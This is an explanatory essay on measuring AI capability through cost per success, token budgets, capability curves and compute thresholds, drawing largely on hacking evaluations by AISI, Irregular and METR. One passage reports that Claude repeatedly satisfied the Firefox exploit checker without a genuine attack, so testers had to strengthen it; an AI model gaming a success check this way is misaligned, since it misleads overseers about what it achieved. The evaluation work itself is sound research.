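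With only one or two successes, the expected cost is still very uncertain. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded twice for about $4,000 in total, or $2,000 per success. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who ran the test, report about 350 runs. With two successes in that many runs, the 95% range for the expected cost is about $550 to $16,500. Even this range is too simple, because the runs began from different flaws, some of which were probably easier to exploit than others.

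### Paying to check the answers

The formula so far leaves out the cost of checking. This can make the measure absurd when the user can't immediately tell whether an attempt worked.

Erol and colleagues demonstrate this by telling Llama-3.1-8B to guess at random on the graduate-level science questions, which are multiple-choice with four options. The guesser is right a quarter of the time, so its cost-of-pass is four times the price of a guess, or about $0.0002. The best real model, with an expert as the fallback, came to $8.07. The guesser looks tens of thousands of times cheaper, but its user can't tell which guesses are right without an expert, who could simply answer the question instead.

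If every attempt needs a check that costs k, the formula becomes

E = (c + k) / p

If someone had to pay $50 to check each run in Irregular's cryptography challenge, the expected cost per success would rise from $224 to about $3,165, almost all of it for checking.

A cheap first filter helps a great deal. If an automatic test can discard the obvious failures without losing any real successes, the user pays for the expensive check only on what remains. When a share q of the remaining candidates are genuine, the cost is

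E = c / p + k / q

If half of the findings are genuine, the $50 check adds $100 per genuine finding, and the total is $324. This is one reason searching for software flaws has been such a good use of AI models. In an earlier project with Claude Opus 4.6, Carlini and colleagues used their automatic tool and sent 112 findings to the makers of Firefox, all of which were real.

A flawed check can also make the cost per success look too low by counting failed attempts as successes. In the test of attacks on Firefox, Claude had to prove success by reading and writing a file that should have been out of its reach. Ben Asher and colleagues had to strengthen the checking program several times because Claude kept finding ways to satisfy it without a genuine attack.

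### When one attempt affects the next

The formula treats attempts as independent, which is reasonable when each attempt starts afresh with the same model, instructions and conditions. Testers have to ensure this. Li and colleagues reset the database before every attempt so that one attempt could not alter the records used by the next.

Users rarely know p in advance, and a string of failures should change their estimate of it. Suppose someone has either the easy or the hard task from the earlier example and doesn't know which. Before starting, they might reasonably expect to pay $51. After ten failures, they almost certainly have the hard task and should expect to pay another $100. The failures are evidence about which task they have, but don't change that task's chance of success on the next attempt.

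An attacker who studies failed attempts and rewrites the instructions may raise p with each round, in which case c/p from the early attempts is too high. For someone who wants many different successes, c/p is too low, because identical runs tend to find the same thing. Carlini and colleagues told each agent to concentrate on a different file to avoid paying for the same flaw hundreds of times. Once the agents have found the easy flaws, each new one is likely to cost more.

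The assumption fails completely when a failure can end the whole effort. Irregular gives the example of a skilled group, often working for a state, that is after one particular system. A failed attempt may alert the defenders, who then close the way in. If each failure has a probability d of doing this, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

With the 1.7% success rate from the cryptography challenge and a 10% risk of detection per failure, the chance of succeeding before being detected is about 15%. If the first failure always leads to detection, the chance is 1.7%. More money for model runs doesn't help in either case, so the success rate is more informative than the cost. An attacker who doesn't care which system they break into can move on to another target, so c/p still gives their expected cost of one success, as long as new targets are easy to find and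 no better defended. Irregular recommends the measure mainly for attackers of this kind, who have little money and many possible targets.

Some legitimate users can't tolerate failures either. For them, *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of agents on everyday tasks, reports the cost of three attempts divided by the share of tasks that a model solved all three times. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.63 per attempt but $2.67 per task solved three times out of three. By the same measure, GPT-5.4 cost $2.69 and GLM 5 Turbo, which was nearly as reliable, cost $0.58.

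Irregular lists several other limitations. Prices change, so it suggests reporting token counts alongside dollars. An attacker may pay less than the testers if they have already invested in good tools, or more if they can't reproduce the testers' scaffold. Live systems also have defences and monitoring that a test environment may lack. For instance, the attacks in the Firefox test worked only because Anthropic had removed some of the browser's protections, including the sandbox that limits the damage from browser flaws.

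The testers' choices also affect the figure. Irregular stopped each run after 100 rounds in the cryptography challenge and after 1,000 in the network challenge, which is partly why the network runs cost ten times as much. Different limits would have changed both c and p.

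## How large must the budget be before a test shows what a model can do?

Every test of an agent needs a limit on tokens, rounds, time or money, like the ones Irregular set, because an agent that hasn't succeeded could otherwise continue indefinitely. If the limit is too low, the tester records failures for attempts that would have succeeded with more tokens, which an attacker can allow by setting a higher limit.

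### The capability curve

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at one task, limits each to 50 million tokens, and records how many tokens each success took. Twenty attempts had succeeded by 5 million tokens, 30 by 10 million and 38 by 50 million. With a limit of 5 million tokens, the tester would have reported a success rate of 20% instead of 38%. A capability curve plots the success rate against the budget, up to the largest budget tested. For a benchmark (a standard set of tasks), the curve averages the success rate over all attempts at all tasks.

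The curve of success rate against token budget can't fall, because an attempt that has succeeded by 5 million tokens has also succeeded by 10 million. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, some of the unfinished attempts would probably have succeeded with more tokens, so the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has flattened, more tokens probably won't help, although a better scaffold still might.

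METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests AI models, distinguishes several ways to use a curve of score against budget. A tester can pick a budget and read off the score, which suits questions about what a given actor could achieve, or pick a score and read off the smallest budget that reaches it, which shows how much it takes to draw out the capability. A tester can do neither with a single published score, and many publications don't even state the budget behind it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, reviewed 61 sources of benchmark scores, mostly developer announcements, and found no token limit in 42 of them and no cost limit in 57.

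Testers usually get the whole curve from one set of long runs, as in the example. METR points out that this works only if the agent would have behaved the same way under a shorter limit. People plan a job differently when they have a day than when they have a week, and an agent that knows its budget may do the same. The low end of a curve taken from long runs may therefore understate what the model could do on a small budget, though nobody knows by how much.

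### Fifty million tokens per attempt

Testers used to have good reason to set low limits. Until late 2025, agents on long hacking tasks tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from mistakes, and extra tokens rarely changed the result. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular reported that this was no longer true. They ran older and newer models on their private hacking tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and up to 1,000 rounds at Irregular. The recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

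AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 25 points in about 4.6 doublings, or a little over 5 points per doubling. Raising the success rate by about 5 points therefore takes an extra 2 million tokens per attempt when the budget is 2 million, and an extra 50 million when it is 50 million.

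Even so, single attempts were cheap. At AISI's limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to about $20 for most hard ones, though a few hard ones averaged near $100. Testing is expensive because testers need many tasks and several attempts at each. A low limit on each attempt saves them a lot of money, but an attacker who cares about one task doesn't need to save money this way.

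### Seven benchmarks

The March results covered only hacking, and AISI and Irregular made too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely. McFadyen and colleagues then looked at other fields. They tested three generations of models from each of two companies (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, with ten attempts per task. They also reused AISI's results on two sets of hacking tasks, which brought the total to 12 models.

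All six models in the main experiment worked in the same simple scaffold. When the history of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the older part. This step, called compaction, lets an attempt continue after its full history becomes too long for the model's context window, the most text the model can take in at once. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, unless a second model judged that it had given the same answer three times in a row.

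The table compares scores at the usual limits with scores at the new, higher ones. Where published limits vary, it uses the highest. The last column shows the average gain in score for each tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
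| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that models have little to gain on the two software benchmarks beyond the usual limits. For TerminalBench, the gain was small mainly because the new limit was only 37% higher than the usual one, and the curve was rising almost as steeply as FrontierMath's. The usual limit of 7.3 million tokens also corresponds to TerminalBench's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median task allows 15 minutes. Published scores may therefore miss much more than the 1.3 points in the table. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary of this work, reports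 that performance on the two software benchmarks rises by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if its slope at the final budget is below one point per tenfold increase in budget. By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The curves were flat for the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had got stuck early in the attack, and for the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, which had completed most of the steps and had little left to gain.

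On HealthBench, all six models' scores leveled off within 16,000 tokens. The models may have lacked medical knowledge that more thinking could not supply, but McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that the scaffold or the grading may have held them back. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores leveled off early while the later models mostly kept improving, though with only 12 problems, the result on a single problem can change this pattern.

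A limit that was more than enough for last year's models may be too low for this year's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance eventually levelled off for models from every period it covers, but that the largest useful budget has grown over time. McFadyen and colleagues traced the progress between generations mostly to solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Newer models also used fewer output tokens per solved task on four of six benchmarks, but showed no clear reduction on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. A test with a low limit favours efficiency and can miss improvements in reliability and in the ability to solve harder tasks.

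### Telling the model whether it is right

In half of the attempts in the main experiment, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct. In the other half, it only confirmed that the answer was saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing more than one answer added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. The other three benchmarks showed no statistically clear effect on whether the model eventually succeeded.

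AISI told the models when they had completed a hacking task, which is realistic because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. But somebody who asks how to make a new compound has no correct answer to check the model's against, so a curve measured with feedback overestimates what that person could get from the model.

The curves without feedback also overstate what a user would get, because they count an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, and the user would still have to work out which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first answer or only the last, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

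### One long attempt or many short ones

A user with 10 million tokens can spend them on one long attempt (serial spending) or on ten separate attempts of 1 million each (parallel spending). McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by using their recorded attempts to calculate how often at least one of ten short attempts would have succeeded. The total budget in each row is the new limit from the table above.

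| Benchmark | Solved by one long attempt | Solved by at least one of ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten short attempts become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |

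Splitting the budget into short attempts worked much better than making one long attempt on the two benchmarks where the model answers questions without tools. On the others, where the model has to write and run code, short attempts did better only near the largest budget, when each attempt had enough tokens to finish the work. The newest models gained the least from splitting the budget. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt.

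Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, offer an explanation. For a given task, the number of tokens a successful attempt needs varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale. If successes on a task nearly always take between 10 and 30 million tokens, then a hundred attempts of 1 million tokens will almost certainly all fail. The formula for repeated attempts still holds, but p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is practically zero. As the token budget per attempt grows, the success rate on each task rises steeply around that task's threshold. The average across a benchmark rises gradually because its tasks have different thresholds.

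Long attempts lose this advantage at large budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) studied four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It used Elo ratings, the chess rating system, to compare each system with itself at different budgets. A 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. Independent attempts improve at a predictable rate on this scale. If one person keeps the best of ten tries and another keeps the best of a hundred similar tries, the second person wins ten times for every loss, so multiplying the budget by ten adds exactly 400 points. Several agents improved faster than this at small budgets because they could build on their earlier work. At large budgets they kept improving, but no faster than they would have through independent attempts.

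A tester who wants to know the most that a budget can buy should therefore try several ways of dividing it.

### The effect on measured trends

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For its hacking tasks, AISI uses a success rate of 80% and limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that old and new models can be compared. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the best models' time horizon on this budget doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026.

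AISI has since recalculated the horizons for a budget of 50 million tokens. The horizon rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models, and from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for another recent model. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens, so the trend among models released over the previous year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A horizon that doubled every five months at the lower budget would double about every three months at the higher one.

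The figure of 14 hours is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. The set can barely measure the best models at either budget, so both horizon estimates are rough.

Doublings can also represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on software tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If hacking tasks behave the same way, AISI's figures of 2 and 14 hours lie in the range where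 longer tasks are harder for models.

Token budgets can grow without AI becoming more expensive compared with people. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising budgets: models may be doing bigger jobs, or they may be spending more relative to what a person would charge for the same job. If an attempt at a 14-hour task cost no more than the most expensive run in AISI's March tests, a success would cost at most $75 at an 80% success rate, far less than 14 hours of a security expert's time.

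### How many tokens does an hour of human work take?

If testers could predict how many tokens a task needs, they would know in advance how high to set the limit. AISI looked for a link with human working time in 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. For each task it took the cheapest successful run by any model and compared the number of tokens with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship was a power law:

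tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens, and with 0.7 it needs about 1.6 times as many. Although the scatter is large, the trend explains why a fixed token limit lowers performance most on long tasks. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

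AISI also gives a rule of thumb that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a job that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. These figures don't fit the exponent. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies the time by 60 and the tokens by a thousand, which implies an exponent of about 1.7. Going from an hour to a working week multiplies the time by about 40 and the tokens by another thousand, which implies about 1.9.

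Loose wording can't explain the whole gap between the exponent and the rule. With an exponent of 1, a working week needs 2,400 times as many tokens as a minute. If the week took a billion tokens, the minute would take over 400,000, well above the "thousands" in the rule. AISI gives the exponent and the rule in the same footnote but doesn't reconcile them. The exponent describes the successes that used the fewest tokens, and the rule may describe more typical runs, but that is a guess.

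The choice between them makes a large difference for long tasks. At 30 million tokens for 20 hours of work, The Last Ones needs 1.5 million tokens per hour. A 40-hour task would need about 60 million tokens in direct proportion, but a billion or more by the rule of thumb. The most expensive run in AISI's March tests cost less than $60 for at most 50 million tokens. At $1.20 per million, the 40-hour task would cost $72 by the first estimate and at least $1,200 by the second. The fitted exponent is based on measurements, so it is the better guide within the range of tasks tested, but few of those tasks are close to a week long.

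### The cheapest point at which to give up

A high limit shows what a model can do, but it is often a wasteful way to use the model. Someone who can start again as often as they like should abandon an attempt once a new one offers better value. The formula c/p gives the best point to stop if c and p both depend on the cut-off, B:

expected cost per success at B = average spending per attempt up to B / chance of success by B

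This example uses the 100 attempts from the start of this section and assumes that tokens cost $1 per million. Five attempts succeed at 2 million tokens, 15 at 5 million, 10 at 10 million, 5 at 20 million and 3 at 50 million. The other 62 never succeed and always run until the cut-off.

| Cut-off (tokens) | Average spending per attempt | Chance of success | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
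| 1 million | $1.00 | 0% | no successes |
| 2 million | $2.00 | 5% | $40.00 |
| 5 million | $4.85 | 20% | $24.25 |
| 10 million | $8.85 | 30% | $29.50 |
| 20 million | $15.85 | 35% | $45.29 |
| 50 million | $35.35 | 38% | $93.03 |

The cost per success falls at first because a slightly longer attempt is much more likely to succeed, then rises because most of the extra money goes to attempts that will never succeed. Raising the cut-off from 5 to 10 million tokens costs another $400 across the 100 attempts and produces 10 more successes, at $40 each. It is cheaper to start new attempts and stop them at 5 million tokens, which costs $24.25 per success.

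The general rule compares the same two prices. Let B be in dollars, C(B) the average spending, F(B) the chance of success by B, and f(B) the rate at which successes are arriving at that point. Raising the cut-off by a small amount adds spending only on the attempts still running, a share 1 − F(B) of the total, and it adds successes at the rate f(B). The cheapest cut-off is where the price of an extra success equals the average price:

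(1 − F(B)) / f(B) = C(B) / F(B)

AISI and Irregular plotted this cost for some of their difficult challenges, and it fell and then rose, as expected. Failed attempts are long in other fields as well. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use software tools, found that failed runs took more rounds than successful ones for all 27 models tested, and about twice as many for the median model.

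Cutting runs off early can save a lot of money. In Irregular's network challenge, the expected cost per success was $965, although the average successful run cost only $7.15. If all the successes came before $10, a cut-off at $10 would reduce the expected cost to at most $240. But an attacker would need some successes to learn where to put the cut-off. If in doubt, it is safer to set it too high than too low. In the example, doubling the best cut-off raises the cost per success by about a fifth, while a cut-off of 1 million tokens is too low for any run to succeed.

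The cheapest cut-off is a poor choice for measuring capability. At 5 million tokens, the model in the example succeeds 20% of the time, barely half its success rate at 50 million. An attacker who gets only one try at a well-defended target would pay for the longer attempt.

An attacker with many possible targets has the opposite incentive. In *Reset-and-Discard (ReD) Improves Coverage at every Budget under Inference Power-Law Scaling*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues analyse how many different questions a model answers for a given total number of attempts. If the user retries each question until the model solves it, the hardest questions take up a growing share of the attempts, so additional attempts solve fewer new questions.

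### A minimum informative budget

AISI is working to define a "minimum informative budget". The tester would check whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its budget grows. If it has, the tester can treat the remaining failures as limits of the model in that setup; otherwise, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. No single budget can work for every test, because by the flatness criterion above, 16,000 tokens were enough for HealthBench, while 50 million were too few for AISI's hacking tasks.

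Finding this budget requires runs that go beyond it, which takes many tokens across a whole benchmark. The full evaluation that Jorgensen and colleagues describe has five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, for a maximum of almost 27 billion tokens. They found that they could distinguish successive generations of models using statistical fits to 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens. But new models also solve new tasks that earlier results don't help predict, and those tasks may be the most important ones for hazardous capabilities.

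Testers can also repeat tasks fewer times. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a program that stops repeating a task once its success rate is known precisely enough. On public sets of questions and writing tasks, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% without affecting the scores. The program requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because the purpose of a test can be to find one rare success. Each run still has to be long enough to show what the model can do.

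The budget a test needs also depends on whom the tester is worried about. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown proposes that developers' safety policies account for realistic heavy spending. Individuals as well as governments could spend enough to matter. At $1.20 per million tokens, a person with $500 could put more than 400 million tokens into a single attempt, over eight times the limit in AISI's March tests.

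## Can the cost be stated in computing operations instead of money?

The number of tokens that $500 buys changes whenever a provider changes its prices, even though the computers do the same work for each token. A token price includes the provider's profit, or its loss if it sells below cost to win customers. The price also depends on the terms of sale, such as Anthropic's batch discount and fast-mode surcharge, although the model does roughly the same arithmetic either way. Counting the arithmetic in FLOPs (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication) would avoid these complications.

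### Counting the operations

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To process a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, so

FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. In many models, they are only a small share of the total. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active.

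An attempt that uses 50 million tokens, the limit in AISI's March tests, on a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^7 = 10^19 FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second would take 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours. (A model this large may not fit on one chip, in which case those 7 chip-hours would be split across several chips.) The formula for repeated attempts also works in FLOP. If such attempts succeeded 1.7% of the time, as in Irregular's cryptography challenge, one success would take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP on average, or roughly 400 chip-hours.

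For most agents, the seven-hour estimate is far too high, because a provider that reuses stored work skips most of the arithmetic for repeated input. In the experiments by Tu and colleagues, 80% to 99% of input tokens came from the cache. If nearly all of the 50 million tokens were input and the same shares were cached, the attempt would take between 4 and 83 minutes of chip time. The actual time would be somewhat longer, because the formula ignores the work of relating each new token to the stored history, and that work grows with the length of the history.

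Chips also work less efficiently when a model writes than when it reads. A model can read thousands of tokens at once, but it usually writes them one at a time. For each token it writes, the chip must fetch the active parameters from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Providers reduce the waste by serving many users together, but writing still tends to use much less of a chip's capacity. This helps explain why GPT-6.2 Astra's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens, although the formula gives both the same number of operations.

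A chip's arithmetic speed is only a rough guide to how much work an agent can do on it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate from November 2026 that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Outsiders can't do the calculation for the strongest models because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the number of active parameters. An outsider could estimate a model's size from its price, but the estimate would depend on the company's profit margin, which counting operations was supposed to exclude.

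### Compute-equivalent gain

Operations can also measure how much an elicitation technique helps. Scores are hard to compare across benchmarks, since ten more points on a mathematics test may represent more or less progress than ten more points on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Calculating it takes four steps:

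1. Measure the performance of a model with training compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model with the same training compute C, with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach the second score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The method assumes efficient training, so C and C′ are the smallest amounts of compute that give those scores. A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much on that test as multiplying the training compute by five would have.

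Davidson and colleagues took all their experimental results from other papers, about models that are now several generations old. One was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On questions about facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20. On another group of questions, it beat a model trained with 7 times as much compute, which shows only that the gain there was more than 7.

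| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, compared with normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | The same |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

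Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The survey is probably the source of the AI Security Institute's range of five to twenty times.

The last column matters because the gain doesn't include the computation needed to produce each answer. The verifier has a slightly higher minimum gain than Toolformer, but it multiplies the computation per answer by 200. Someone who needs a single answer may not mind if a normal answer costs a few cents, but a company that answers millions of questions would prefer Toolformer.

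The one-time costs are small percentages of a very large training cost. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million. At that scale, 0.1% is $50,000, which a large company can easily afford but someone with $500 cannot. That figure also excludes the wages of the people who do the work.

Davidson and colleagues list several reasons to treat the figures as rough. Many, including those for Toolformer, are lower limits. Gains are often narrow. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of over 3,900 on that task but none on many other language tests. The conversion also depends on the model family, because some families improve faster as training compute grows. It's unclear how much several techniques achieve together, so a tester can't assume their gains multiply.

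The size of the training run matters too. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new model design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP of training and a factor of 4 at 10^25. A gain measured on a small model may therefore be a poor predictor of the gain on a large one.

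This limits one of the more ambitious uses of computing operations as a unit. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had raised compute efficiency 12-fold, while better model designs and training methods had raised it 3.7-fold. Their largest training runs used 10^19 FLOP, no more than the single long attempt above, so the split could differ for commercial models.

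### Trading training for running compute

Reasoning step by step raises a model's score by using more operations each time the model runs. More training, which the developer pays for, can also raise the score. So, within limits, someone who wants a given level of performance can choose between the two.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a rule of thumb for the exchange in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay for a research organisation. It uses orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

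effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of running

By this rule, running a model with ten times as much compute has about the same effect as training it with five times as much (10^0.7 ≈ 5). The research that Ord cites supports figures from about three to ten times.

In MIRI's more recent analysis, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla looked for the same trade-off between training and running in benchmark results. To score 70% on a set of graduate-level science questions, leading models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, so ten times as much running is worth about seven times as much training. The analysis instead gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would fit Ord's 0.7 almost exactly.

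Even the corrected figure is in tokens, and a token takes fewer operations in a smaller model. If the models with less training also had a third as many active parameters, 14 times the tokens would take less than 5 times the operations. The difference in active parameters isn't always that large. gpt-oss-120b was trained with nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters.

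Extra tokens can substitute for training compute only within a limited range. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget, and that extra tokens eventually stopped helping. Their value also varied by task. On a benchmark of scientific programming, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much from each additional token as gpt-oss-20b did, but on a test of customer service the smaller model gained more. Larger models generally gained more per token on the harder benchmarks, which suggests that extra tokens are a poor substitute for training when the task is hard, but that comparison covers only two models.

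### Legal thresholds on training compute

Several laws and proposals use training compute to decide which models need special oversight. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, had one of 10^26. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, three times as many as running the model, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. The model in our example would reach the European threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The 50-million-token attempt uses a millionth as much compute as the European threshold, and this compute doesn't count towards it.

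Ord argues that this leaves a gap, because a developer could stay below the threshold and users could make up the difference by running the model for longer. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual compute performs like one trained with 10^27. The rule of thumb gives 10^26.8, which is still well above both thresholds.

This argument is weakest in assuming that someone can use 10,000 times as much compute productively. Ord acknowledges that many techniques stop helping long before that, but notes that OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much as the smaller o1-mini. Ruiloba Portilla replies that diminishing returns limit what extra compute can add when running a model, so thresholds are still useful if they allow for some improvement from it.

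That reply is convincing for exam questions, which make up much of the data, but less so for hacking, where McFadyen and colleagues found that models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Nobody has shown a thousandfold gain in effective training compute on such tasks, but the exam results don't rule it out.

Price also limits how people could use this gap in the threshold. With 10,000 times the compute, an answer that normally costs five cents would cost $500, and a $10 agent run would cost $100,000. Someone with a small budget could afford the $500 answer once, but not the agent run. Ord points out that users with more money can buy better answers from the same model, and that open-weight models become less dangerous if each user must pay for a lot of running compute. Rich actors could therefore benefit from the gap long before poor ones could.

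Adding running compute to the legal threshold would be difficult because the present rules classify a model once, when the developer trains it, while running compute depends on how each user runs the model. Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models that have had extra training to make good use of long reasoning, but concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

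MIRI has proposed an international agreement with stricter limits. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. It would also prohibit post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training, above 10^23 FLOP. The post-training limit would still allow a lot of elicitation. Toolformer's fine-tuning used 0.1% as much compute as its model's training run, and the same share of a 10^24 FLOP run would be only 10^21 FLOP.

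Davidson and colleagues instead recommend a safety buffer, meaning that developers would introduce protections before a model reached a dangerous level of capability, because someone might later discover techniques that make it more capable. The size of the buffer is hard to choose because a technique may help very little in general but a great deal in one hazardous field.

Developers can also use the compute spent running a model to train it further. DeepMind did this in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It played 25,000 games, using a long search to choose each move. DeepMind then trained it to predict those moves, so that it played better without searching, and could repeat the process from a stronger starting point. If the developer of a language model did the same, a threshold that counted only the final training run would miss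 most of the computation. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for this exist, since models have become cheaper to run, but the public data can't show whether companies are doing it.

### The changing value of a training FLOP

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers different capabilities each year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, collects three estimates of the rate. The first is that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. The second, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is about fourfold progress a year. The third, about threefold a year, is based on the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. At these rates, a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP of training today will need 10^24 in about two years.

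The agreement may be partly luck. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that other statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

New data in November 2026 made the yardstick look even less stable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss for 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

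The old relationship between compute and performance could still hold if OpenAI only used much more compute. But if it found better methods or data, a FLOP of training now achieves more than it used to, and older estimates of compute-equivalent gain are out of date.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests a mixture. OpenAI had struggled to scale up this stage of training for two years, so when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research and a stock of unused compute at once. A measurement problem is also possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord suspects one, but doubts it. The loss figures alone can't settle the question.

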